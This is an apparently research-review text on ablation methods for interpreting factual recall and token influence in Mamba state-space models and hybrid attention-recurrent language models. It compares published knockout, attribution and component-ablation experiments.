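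Edge ablation is therefore still possible, because the obstacle applies only to subtraction. A researcher can run the convolution and the recurrence a second time with $a_k$ replaced, and use the result only at the reader's position. This extends the two-state method for linear attention to start before the convolution. If the source is within three positions of the reader, the convolution also affects $C_q$, so the researcher must decide how to handle the reader's own settings. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on Mamba.

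### Replacing a token's input with an average

After the subtraction failed, Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the source for all later positions by replacing $a_k$ with its average over 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They replaced it before the convolution, so the copies in the next three positions also lost the token's information.

The knockout experiments used 700 facts from six relations, such as a company's headquarters or an athlete's sport. For each fact, they ablated a group of tokens in a window of ten layers and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. Blocking the relation tokens lowered that probability by up to 50%, with the largest effect in early-to-middle layers.

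Blocking the subject produced two dips. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute the dip in the early layers to the model combining the tokens of a name. The dip at layers 43–48 suggests that the model then passes information about the subject to later tokens.

Later layers could compensate for ablating only the last subject token if this happened very early, but there was a dip around layers 20–21, by which point the model seems to need the whole name. After layer 30, the curve followed the one for the whole subject, with a weaker effect. One reason may be that the last token isn't always the most informative. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, the tokens of "Eiffel" identify the landmark better than "Tower" does.

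A different method supports the late dip. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the subject of each prompt, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, then restored single vectors from the original run. Restoring the vector at the last subject token recovered much of the right answer's probability up to layer 46 and almost none after that. When they restored the vector at the last position of the prompt instead, recovery jumped to nearly complete after layer 46. Information about the subject therefore seems to reach the last position around that layer, which is within the range where the ablation did its damage. These tests used 400 facts and replaced nothing with an average, so the agreement between the two methods is unlikely to come from the choice of replacement.

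The early dip is harder to interpret. Attention knockout leaves the source's own vector intact, but replacing $a_k$ also changes the output $y_k$ at position $k$. Mamba has no MLPs, so its blocks have to both gather facts about a subject and pass them on. An early ablation may therefore damage the subject's own vector as well as block its influence on other tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that their method changes the tokens between the source and the end of the prompt, so they make no strong claim about the last position.

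An average input substituted for a token still decays the state and writes to it, so the substitution is not equivalent to skipping the token. Suppose the state is 4, and the original token halves it and adds 1, giving 3. If the average input multiplies the state by 0.8 and adds 0.5, the result is 3.7. Of the 0.7 increase, −0.5 comes from the smaller write and +1.2 from retaining more of the earlier state. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from tokens before the ablated one.

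In a pure Mamba-1 model, position $k$ passes only $a_k$ to later positions within a block. Replacing $a_k$ in every layer would therefore remove all information about the token, but it would also add an average token in its place. In Mamba-2, the decay comes directly from the block's input, so the researcher would have to replace the decay at that position too.

### Setting single matrix entries to zero

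Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to edge ablation. They set $M_{qk}$ to zero, with $q$ as the last position of the prompt and $k$ covering the subject tokens, the relation tokens, the first token or the last token itself. Mamba-2 normally never computes the full matrix, so they rewrote its layer to compute it.

The experiments covered Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 at three sizes each, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Falcon-Mamba, a Mamba-1 model with 7 billion parameters. They also included knockouts on GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral for comparison. The main experiments used windows of nine layers and 672 COUNTERFACT prompts that all the compared models completed correctly. Testing each model on every prompt it completed correctly produced similar curves.

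In all models, blocking information flow from the subject tokens to the last position in the later-middle layers lowered the answer's probability. In the Mamba models, the layers most sensitive to this were about 70% of the way through the network. Endy and colleagues think this dependence on the subject may be a universal property of language models.

GPT-2 depended strongly on the relation tokens in the first layers and less and less after that. The Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking these tokens late in the network first lowered the answer's probability, then raised it as the window moved to higher layers.

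Blocking the first token did a lot of damage in GPT-2 and nearly all the other transformers, but not in the Mamba models.

Cutting the last token's link to itself, $M_{qq}$, in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 unexpectedly raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The same rise appeared in Falcon-Mamba but not in Mamba-2. By cutting the link in one layer at a time, Endy and colleagues traced the rise in Mamba-1 to the final layer. They leave the explanation to future work.

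The models completed all the prompts correctly, so the right answer was also their top prediction. The knockout may raise the probability of the top prediction whether it is right or wrong, so the result does not show that the last token normally hides the answer. The final normalisation could cause this effect if the token's own contribution is large, because removing that contribution lets the normalisation scale up the rest of the vector. Running the same knockout on prompts that the models get wrong would test whether the effect depends on the answer being right. If the probability of a wrong answer also rose to nearly 1, the effect would have little to do with factual recall.

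The relation often ends with the last token, as in "is owned by", so the rise from blocking the relation may partly have the same cause. But this can't be the whole explanation, since in Mamba-2 blocking the relation produces the rise and blocking the last token doesn't.

Window size affected these models much as it affected transformers. Blocking nine layers did far more damage to the smallest Mamba-1, where they make up 37.5% of the model, than to larger models. With smaller windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones.

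### Slow and fast features

The decay also allows a kind of ablation that transformers don't. Endy and colleagues sorted the channels of each layer by how slowly they decay, according to a learned constant. They cut the link from the subject to the last position in only the slowest third or only the fastest third. Cutting it in the slow channels had nearly the same effect as cutting it in all channels, while cutting it in the fast ones had little or no effect.

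Much of this result follows from arithmetic. A channel with a decay of 0.95 keeps 60% of a write after ten tokens, but one with a decay of 0.5 keeps only 0.1%. The matrix entry for a distant subject is already close to zero in a fast channel, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. The result still confirms that the learned constant is a useful guide to the actual decay, which also depends on the step size at each token. A fast channel could retain information about the subject if the steps in between were small.

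The result does not show that the model needs the slow third in particular. Endy and colleagues call this analysis correlational. A random third of the channels would have been a useful control, because a large effect from one group of components doesn't rule out an equally large effect from another. Jiang and Zhang (2026) report an example in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. They selected one set of heads in Mamba-2 for high activation and another for response to the start-of-text token, and the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads in the larger model. In both Mamba-2 models they tested this way, switching off either set raised the loss near the start of a text, and the high-activation set did at least as much damage as the other.

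### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Sen Sharma and colleagues | Endy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mamba-2.8b | Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba |
| Facts | 700 | 672 |
| Intervention | Source ablation, with an average input | Edge ablation to the last position, with a zero entry |
| Window | 10 layers, placed around the plotted layer | 9 layers, plotted by the first layer |
| Copies made by the convolution | Blocked | Left in place |
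| Main subject effect | Early layers and layers 43–48 | About 70% of the way through |
| Main relation effect | Early-to-middle layers | Later layers |

The studies agree well on the subject tokens. In a model with 64 layers, a window that starts 70% of the way through covers roughly layers 45 to 53. Sen Sharma and colleagues found their late dip with windows centred on layers 43 to 48. The two ranges overlap and differ by a few layers at most, although the studies used different datasets, interventions and replacement values. The edge ablation doesn't produce the early dip, which is expected if the early layers combine the subject's tokens with one another and don't yet send anything to the last position.

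The results seem to contradict each other on the relation. In one study, Mamba depended on the relation in early-to-middle layers, and in the other, only in later layers. Both could be true if the relation words first exchange information among themselves and the last position receives the result later. Source ablation blocks both steps, while edge ablation to the last position blocks only the second.

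The convolution is another possible explanation. Relation words usually come just before the end of the prompt, within reach of the last position's convolution. In "Beats Music is owned by", the last position receives "is" and "owned" through the convolution in every layer, regardless of any change to the matrix entries. An edge ablation that leaves the convolution open could therefore miss an early dependence on the relation. This would weaken one of the main contrasts Endy and colleagues draw between GPT-2 and Mamba, since the knockout in GPT-2 closes every direct route from the relation to the last position in the blocked layers.

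Their description supports this interpretation. They zero entries in Ali and colleagues' matrix, which multiplies the inputs after the convolution. They also list the convolution among the "token-independent operations" that their method can't explain, although it combines up to four tokens. They cite "convolution and softmax layers" as the cause of the difficulty that Sen Sharma and colleagues reported, but the obstacle was SiLU, and the Mamba block contains no softmax.

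Edge ablation worked for Endy and colleagues but failed for Sen Sharma and colleagues, apparently because the two groups applied different standards. Sen Sharma and colleagues wanted to remove a token's information completely and found that the model could often still use it. Endy and colleagues looked for a drop in the answer's average probability, which can happen even when some of the information gets through.

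Blocking a whole subject also blocks more paths for information than blocking one token. In a five-token subject, the copies of the first token all land inside the subject, so the knockout blocks them too. Only the last three tokens leave copies in the words after the subject.

A leak usually makes the measured effect too small, so the drop from blocking the subject is credible evidence that the last position reads it through the state. Flat curves are less reliable as evidence of no effect, especially for sources close to the end of the prompt. Endy and colleagues could check this by also removing the source from the convolutions at the next three positions. No published replication of either study appears to do so.

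### How much the convolution carries

Attribution methods give some idea of the size of the leak. They divide a layer's output among the input tokens without removing anything. In LaTIM, Pitorro and Treviso assign the copies made by the convolution back to the token they came from. In simplified notation, the contribution of token $k$ to position $q$ is

$$y_{q \leftarrow k} = \sum_{m=0}^{3} \big(M_{q,k+m} + \delta_{q,k+m} D\big)\, c_{k+m}^{(k)}$$

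Here $c_{k+m}^{(k)}$ is the part of the input at position $k+m$ that came from token $k$, and $\delta$ is 1 when its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise. The $m=0$ term is roughly what a single-entry knockout removes, and the terms with $m$ from 1 to 3 are the leak. In the earlier example with the shortened convolution, the formula gives 2 + 4 = 6, the first token's full contribution.

SiLU still prevents an exact split. Pitorro and Treviso approximate one by applying SiLU to each part separately, the first option in the list above. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model, their measure of the error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. When they removed the SiLU after the convolution and trained the model further, the error fell to zero and translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4 on COMET, an automatic score). In a model modified this way, subtracting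 a token together with its copies would be exact, at least for the token's content.

They compared their method with the hidden attention matrices and with MambaLRP, which passes the relevance of an output backwards through the layers of Mamba-1. One test used small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens, and a good method should link each copied token to its original. The other compared the links each method found between German and English words with reference alignments. The table gives the results for Mamba-1. A higher copying score is better, and guessing scores about 0.5. For the alignment error, lower is better.

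| Method | Applied to | Copying (AUC) | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | One layer | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LaTIM, vector length | One layer | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MambaLRP | All layers | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, effect on the output | All layers | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The raw hidden attention matrices align words poorly, with almost twice the error of the best LaTIM variant. On copying, the gap was larger in Mamba-2, where LaTIM scored 0.98 and hidden attention 0.79. This suggests that a matrix entry is a poor measure of how much one position draws on a particular token, so setting the entry to zero may remove much less than the researcher intended.

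The convolution doesn't account for all of the gap, because LaTIM also includes the gate and the output matrix. The copying test counts slightly shifted links as correct, which may favour methods that spread a token's contribution over several positions. For translation, the single-layer methods could use their best layer. Among methods that cover the whole model, MambaLRP aligned words better than LaTIM. None of these scores measures the effect of removing a token, so they support the case for closing the convolution in a knockout but don't show how much the curves would change.

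### The missing first-token effect

Endy and colleagues relate the absence of a first-token effect to earlier findings that attention sinks are stronger where attention is normalised. This is plausible because a Mamba layer has no fixed amount of weight to distribute across tokens.

The comparison with GPT-2 is uneven. The GPT-2 experiments used the code of Geva and colleagues, which masks scores before the softmax. This removes the first token's content and also redistributes its weight to the other tokens, whereas setting an entry to zero in Mamba removes only the content.

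A fairer baseline would set the first token's attention weight to zero in GPT-2 without renormalising. In other transformers, zeroing the first token's value did little harm. If the same holds for GPT-2, this measurement would show much less difference between the architectures. They would still use the first token differently, but the difference would be in the weight it absorbs, not the information it supplies.

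The start of a text can also matter in Mamba, which has no softmax. Jiang and Zhang describe a "state sink", in which many channels and heads take an unusually large step at boundary tokens, such as the start-of-text token and line breaks. A large step writes the current token strongly into the state and clears much of what was there before. They selected the components that do this specifically for the start-of-text token, switched off their output in all layers, and measured the loss on the next eight tokens. This raised the loss by more than switching off random channels did, by 3.76 nats in the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 and 2.13 nats in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the difference was 1.84 nats.

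The same ablation reduced the two largest models' success at retrieving a fact hidden in a 1,024-token text from all 30 trials to none. In Mamba-2, switching off other heads with equally large step-size inputs did not impair retrieval, so the effect seems specific to the selected heads. In Mamba-1, the equivalent control also reduced the success rate to zero, so the result provides little evidence about the state sink.

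These findings are compatible with the flat first-token curve, because Jiang and Zhang switched off components for every token in the text, while Endy and colleagues cut one link between two positions. The selected components may do more than process the first token, and the first token may influence the answer through tokens in between. Skipping the first token in every layer would measure its total influence on a distant answer, but neither study did this.

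Jiang and Zhang also removed the token-dependent part of the step size in the selected Mamba-2 heads, leaving a learned constant. This changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while switching off the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. On the predictions tested, these heads could therefore do nearly as well when every token decayed the state by the same amount. If this holds more widely, a knockout in Mamba-2 that removes a token's write but leaves its decay in place would miss little of the token's effect.

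In the corresponding test on Mamba-1, the researchers set the entire step size to zero, including the constant. When a channel's step size is zero at every token, its state stays empty because nothing is written to it, and only the $D$ term is left. This is almost the same as switching off the channel, which raised the loss by 3.97 and 1.87 nats. The test itself raised the loss by 3.02 and 1.71 nats on the tokens after the start of the text. This seems to be the opposite result, but the two architectures may differ less in their use of the decay than the results make it appear.

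## Hybrid models: what masking the attention layers does and does not remove

Masking a token in every attention layer completely ablates it in a pure transformer but not in a hybrid. A hybrid's recurrent layers still process the masked token and pass its content to later positions. How much gets through depends on how the model combines its layers and how it was trained.

### How hybrids combine recurrence and attention

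Most hybrids interleave whole recurrent layers with whole softmax attention layers. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes diagrams of open models' architectures, explains that most of the layers are recurrent, so the model can process long texts more efficiently, and a few softmax layers give it access to individual earlier tokens.

The table shows how much the proportions vary. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) gives the figures for RecurrentGemma and Jamba. The others come from Raschka's overview and two of his later articles, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* and *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

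| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 18 | 8 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 28 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 |

Other hybrids run the two mechanisms side by side. In the smallest Falcon-H1 model, each of the 36 blocks sends its input through a Mamba-2 path and an attention path and adds the results (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026, *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*).

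Hybrid models can also mix softmax and linear attention by head. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted a small Qwen3 model by keeping softmax attention only in the heads that mattered most for finding information in long texts and making the other heads in the same layer linear. With seven linear heads for every softmax head, the model did as well on long texts as an interleaved hybrid with a ratio of three to one.

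Hybrids are now common among the leading open models. One is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Alibaba uses the three-to-one pattern throughout its main Qwen3.5 line. But Raschka lists DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 under sparse or compressed attention, which makes attention more efficient without a recurrent state. Tan and colleagues say that several developers settled on full or sparse attention after finding linear and full attention hard to train together. It is therefore worth checking a current open model's layer list before running a knockout on it.

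### One token through four layers

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* put K3's attention layers at every fourth position from 4 to 92, and at 93. In each group of four, the first three layers are recurrent.

Take a source, a relay and an answer position, in that order, in one such group. The source's vector starts with one unit of content. In each recurrent layer, the relay adds 0.2 of the source's content to its own vector. The answer position is one step further away, so after decay it gets only 0.1 of the source's content, plus 0.2 of whatever the relay holds. (The example ignores MLPs, renormalisation and the erase step.)

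After one layer, the relay holds 0.2 and the answer position 0.1. After two, they hold 0.4 and 0.24, and after three, 0.6 and 0.42. The attention layer then adds 0.5 of the source's content and 0.3 of the relay's to the answer position, which brings it to 0.42 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 1.1.

| Intervention on the source | Content at the answer position |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| Masked in the attention layer | 0.6 |
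| Skipped in the three recurrent layers | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

Masking the source in the attention layer removes only the direct read of 0.5. The answer position already held 0.42 and gets another 0.18 from the unmasked relay, so more than half of the content still reaches it.

The two partial ablations remove 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to the full 1.1 because every path to the answer leaves the source's position exactly once, through either an attention layer or a recurrent one. In a real model, MLPs and gates are non-linear, so the two effects need not add up to the full effect.

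If we masked the token in all of K3's attention layers, the other 69 layers could still carry its content to later positions. The first three layers also spread that content before any attention layer runs. Jamba also has three recurrent layers before its first attention layer, and RecurrentGemma has two.

The masked token also still weakens and erases what earlier tokens stored in the recurrent state. Masking only the attention layers therefore leaves in place part of the token's own content and all of its effect on how the recurrent state stores other content.

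If masking attention to a token changes the output a lot, the model relied on that attention, subject to the usual doubts about renormalisation. If the output barely changes, this is even weaker evidence than in a transformer that the token didn't matter, because the recurrent layers may still have carried its content.

### What a complete ablation would have to change

A complete ablation has to stop the token from influencing later positions in every layer. The table combines attention masking with the settings for skipping a token in a recurrent layer.

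| Part of the model | Change at the ablated token |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Set its score to minus infinity for every later reader |
| Sparse attention | Also exclude it when the layer selects which tokens to attend to |
| Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention | Set the update strength $\beta$ to 0 and all decays to 1 |
| Mamba-2 | Set the step size to 0 |
| Short convolution, where there is one | Remove the token from the sums at the next few positions |
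| MLPs and mixture-of-experts layers | Nothing, because they process each position separately |

To remove a token's contribution in a parallel block like Falcon-H1's, the researcher has to change the attention path and the Mamba-2 path separately. In a model like HydraHead, the researcher masks the token in the softmax heads and skips it in the linear heads of the same layer.

The entry for sparse attention applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an update from November 2026. As Raschka describes it, the attention layers attend to only up to 2,048 selected earlier positions for each query. If the researcher masks the token after this selection, it still takes up one of those places. If she excludes it before the selection, another token can take its place, as would happen if the text had never contained the ablated token. The two methods differ only when there are more than 2,048 positions to choose from.

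These changes have to apply from the moment the model reaches the token. In a transformer that has already processed a prompt, the researcher can still mask one token so that tokens processed afterwards can't attend to it. A saved recurrent state contains the token mixed with everything else, so she has to run the model again from that token onwards to get a state without it.

Kimi K3 has no position encodings in any layer, which allows a shortcut. Deleting the token from the input should give later positions the same vectors as masking it in every attention layer and skipping it in every recurrent one. For an exact match, any short convolution must also skip the token instead of leaving a gap. The deletion also has to be made in the tokenised sequence, because deleting the token from the text could change how the neighbouring text is tokenised.

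If an ablation closes every route, later predictions can't depend on which token is at the ablated position. To check this, a researcher can run the ablation twice with different tokens there and compare the later output distributions. Any KL divergence above numerical error means that a route is still open. In a hybrid with only its attention layers masked, the size of this divergence would show how much the difference between the two tokens still affects later predictions. It is best to test several dissimilar tokens, since two similar ones could produce nearly the same output even when a route is open.

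### Switching off a whole component

Most ablation experiments on hybrids switch off a component, such as all the attention layers, instead of a token. This blocks one route of influence for every token at once, whereas ablating a token requires blocking all of that token's routes. A model that fails without attention evidently needs it for something, but the failure doesn't show how much of any one token's influence passed through the attention layers.

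Michalak and Abreu switched off attention heads in RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to repeat one sentence, the needle, from a long text. The needle recommended something to do in San Francisco, and the rest of the text was essays by Paul Graham. Each model got 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with the needle at ten different depths. The score depended on how many of the needle's key phrases appeared in the answer.

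With all attention heads switched off, every model scored 0%. In the main version of the test, the heads were off only while the model wrote its answer, so the recurrent layers had processed the needle normally. Giving the model the text and question twice, a technique intended to help recurrent models with retrieval, made no difference. Jamba achieved near-perfect retrieval with only the 15% of heads that had the most focused attention.

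Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends only on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Switching off attention also changes the input of every later recurrent layer, so a retrieval failure could be partly due to that change. Their check for general damage gave mixed results. Without attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, which tests language understanding, but about 42 points on MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They suggest that harder tasks need retrieval, but general damage would explain the MMLU result equally well.

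Borobia and colleagues switched off each component in turn in two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-0.8B (18 recurrent and 6 attention layers) and Falcon-H1-0.5B. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Model | Normal perplexity | Recurrent part off | Attention off |
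|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

In both models, removing the recurrent part harmed predictions on ordinary text far more than removing attention did. The comparison is uneven for Qwen3.5, because it has 18 recurrent layers and only 6 attention layers, and switching off a layer also removes its MLP. Falcon-H1 provides better evidence, even though its difference is smaller, because every block has one recurrent path and one attention path, and the MLPs stay in place.

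Benchmark accuracy separated the components much less clearly. Switching off either one reduced both models to about chance on MMLU. Removing the same number of randomly chosen layers or paths gave almost the same average accuracy over five benchmarks, so these scores mostly reflect how much of the network was removed.

The random controls for perplexity are harder to interpret because one trial dominates the average. Borobia and colleagues report an average perplexity of 41,154 after removing six random layers from Qwen3.5, compared with 625 after removing the six attention layers. One of the five random trials, in which the first layer was among those removed, gave 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. The attention layers were therefore more important than a typical random set of six, although the overall average suggests the opposite.

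The first layer of Qwen3.5 is recurrent, and early layers mattered most in Falcon-H1 too. Switching off the recurrent paths in the first third of Falcon-H1's blocks lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, while switching them off in the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. Switching off the attention paths instead gave 27.8% and 55.3%. This matters for token ablation because, in an interleaved model, the early recurrent layers spread a token's content before the first attention layer.

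The two studies are compatible. Repeating an exact sentence from far back seems to require attention, while most predictions in ordinary text depend more on the recurrent part, perhaps because they need mainly recent words. If so, masking only the attention layers would miss more of a token's influence on ordinary predictions than on exact retrieval. This is a guess, because the experiments tested components rather than individual tokens. Removing the recurrent layers may also make the vectors too unusual for the rest of the network to process. Borobia and colleagues used short prompts and models below one billion parameters, and they warn against assuming the same ratios in larger models.

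### Hiding one sentence from attention only

Michalak and Abreu also ran an experiment that comes close to a token ablation. In RecurrentGemma-2B, they set all attention weights on the needle to zero and left the other weights and the recurrent layers unchanged. They did this while the model processed the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or during both. The table shows the scores, along with two of their other conditions.

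| Attention while processing the prompt | Attention while writing the answer | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 50.3 |
| Needle hidden | Normal | 63.0 |
| Normal | Needle hidden | 3.7 |
| Needle hidden | Needle hidden | 0.0 |
| Switched off | Normal | 68.8 |
| Normal | Only the needle visible | 85.7 |

The fourth row is the hybrid equivalent of masking a sentence in every attention layer. The recurrent layers had full access to the needle, but the model reproduced none of it, so the recurrent state carried too little information to matter for this task and this model.

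The needle may have affected the output even if the score is zero, because the score counts only exact phrases. A model that retained only that the answer involved a park would score zero. Comparing the output distributions with and without the needle would detect weaker effects. Exact copying is also the task on which a fixed-size state is least likely to succeed, so the result may not apply to a token that sets the topic or tone.

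The last row works as a control. Hiding everything except the needle disturbs attention much more than hiding the needle does, yet it improved retrieval, so the failure in the fourth row is not just a side effect of changing the attention weights. The higher scores are still puzzling. Several interventions that left the needle visible during the answer beat the unmodified model, in one case by 35 points, so its normal score of 50.3% is a poor baseline for measuring effect sizes.

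The fifth row casts doubt on the claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. With attention switched off during the prompt, only the recurrent layers could move information between positions, yet the model still found and copied the needle once attention was available again. To copy a sentence word by word, attention usually has to find the token that follows the word just written, which requires each position to hold some information about the one before it. Here, that information must have come from the recurrent layers, so they probably helped prepare what attention later retrieved, even if they couldn't retrieve it alone.

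The small difference between 3.7% and 0.0% points to other tokens relaying information about the needle. RecurrentGemma's attention layers reach back only 2,048 tokens, and some needles were further away than that. Michalak and Abreu suggest that tokens in between had attended to the needle while the model processed the prompt and stored information about it in their own keys and values.

### Converted models that bypass the recurrent part

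A layer diagram doesn't show how much a model uses its recurrent part. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) studied trained transformers that had been converted into hybrids with a method called LoLCATs. In these models, softmax attention covers a sliding window of recent tokens (64 in the models they converted themselves), linear attention covers everything older, and the layer combines the two outputs.

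They switched off each part without further training and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks, mostly of common-sense reasoning.

| Model | Original transformer | Full hybrid | Window only | Linear part only | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68.26 | 65.48 | 65.56 | 34.78 | 34.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.32 | 67.55 | 66.08 | 33.55 | 34.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.01 | 71.08 | 71.45 | 33.96 | 33.93 |

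The linear part alone did no better than no attention at all, and two of the three models did slightly better without it. The last row comes from the published LoLCATs models, so the problem isn't specific to the reimplementation. Llama-3-8B is a partial exception, since without the linear part it lost 6.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation.

The likely cause is the training target. LoLCATs trains the combined output of the softmax window and the linear part to match the original attention, and the softmax window can achieve most of that match alone. When Benfeghoul and colleagues instead trained the linear part of Mistral-7B to match the original output by itself, the linear part alone scored 47.23 before any fine-tuning, compared with 35.41 under the combined target. They also propose switching off the softmax window at random during training, so the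 model must learn to use the linear part.

In a model that bypasses its linear part, masking a token in the softmax windows should remove nearly all of the token's effect on tasks like these. In a hybrid trained from scratch, such as Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1, the component ablations suggest the recurrent part contributes much more, so the same mask could leave much of the token's effect intact. The completeness check with two different tokens would show which case applies, but the ratio of layers would not.

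### Which predictions recurrent layers improve

Comparing a hybrid with a transformer gives some indication of which tokens depend on recurrence. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared Olmo 3, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid, which combines attention with recurrent layers. Both are 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with the same tokeniser and similar training data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 6 trillion training tokens for each.

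Li and Merrill gave both models the same texts and compared their losses on every token. The hybrid's loss was lower on most kinds of token, by 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs and by 0.024 on function words such as "the" and "of". A difference of 0.038 nats means the hybrid gave the right token about 4% more probability on average. This advantage nearly vanished when the token completed a long sequence that had already appeared in the text. It was also smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones.

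They then wrote prompts in which the answer depended on text 32 to 1,024 tokens earlier. The hybrid was better at choosing a pronoun for a person with a given role and at recalling which of two entities had a given attribute, while the transformer was better at closing a bracket or tag at every distance. So distance alone doesn't determine which architecture does better.

A comparison of three smaller 1-billion-parameter models (a transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid) separates the effects of attention and recurrence more clearly. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than both the transformer and the hybrid. On content words that didn't complete a repeated sequence, the recurrent model beat the transformer, and the hybrid did best. The result on repeated sequences fits the needle experiment, in which exact copying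 failed without attention to the needle.

Li and Merrill removed nothing from any model, so their results can't show whether a token contributed through the attention layers or the recurrent layers. A hybrid may predict a pronoun better because its recurrent layers carry the information about the person, or because they help its attention layers find the right name. Ai2's summary of the study, *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), says only that the hybrid's advantage on content words is perhaps related to tracking a changing state.

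The comparison suggests good test cases for token ablation. If recurrence carries the information about people and attributes, masking a name in the attention layers should change the later choice of pronoun less than masking a phrase changes an exact repetition of it. Skipping the same tokens in the recurrent layers should instead change the pronoun more than the repetition.

### Sightline on a Mamba-2 hybrid

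Sightline, which predicts from attention weights whether an input reached the output, also indicates what the attention layers miss. Xu and colleagues tested it on Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, whose 42 layers include 21 Mamba-2 layers and only 4 attention layers. Sightline uses the weights from those four and nothing from the recurrent Mamba-2 layers, so it has 480 numbers per input, compared with 3,456 for Qwen3-8B.

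Sightline's macro-F1 on the hybrid was 81.1, compared with 79.1 for ContextCite and 78.7 for replacing the input, but neither difference is statistically significant. On the three transformers, Sightline led the best other method by 4.5 to 6.2 points, and those differences are significant. When Xu and colleagues gave the other methods the same training labels and some basic facts about each call, such as its length, Sightline was significantly ahead on all four models.

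The hybrid's lower score could mean that some inputs reached the output through the Mamba-2 layers without leaving a clear trace in the attention weights, but another experiment makes this harder to conclude. Xu and colleagues had each model process prompts and outputs from the other models, then made predictions from its attention weights. The rows show which model wrote the output, and the columns show which model's attention Sightline used.

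| Model that wrote the output | Qwen3-8B | Granite | Gemma | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| Granite | 84.9 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemma | 85.3 | 84.5 | 86.7 | 82.5 |
| Nemotron | 83.2 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 81.1 |

All three transformers were better than Nemotron's own attention at predicting which inputs Nemotron had used. But Nemotron's attention also scored lowest on outputs that the transformers had written, so the weakness isn't limited to inputs that passed through its recurrent layers. Its four attention layers may provide too little information for the classifier. Every model also did worst on Nemotron's outputs, which accounts for another point or two.

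Exact copying again seems to depend on attention. Using only Nemotron's four attention layers, Sightline identified every planted value that the model repeated and almost always ranked duplicated values above unrelated distractors. Sightline is therefore more likely to miss inputs that influence the output without appearing in it, such as those that settle a decision.

For their comparison with leave-one-out removal, Xu and colleagues removed each whole input from both the attention layers and the state-space path of Nemotron, a hybrid model. They used this ablation only to classify inputs, with a macro-F1 of 75.2. They give the share of the effect that took the direct attention route for Qwen3-8B, but not for Nemotron.

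The other closest experiments each intervened on only one type of layer. Michalak and Abreu hid a sentence from attention, and Young deleted single writes from recurrent heads in Qwen3.5. Measuring how much of a token's effect passes through each type of layer would require ablating the same token in the attention layers, in the recurrent layers and in both, and none of these studies compares all three.
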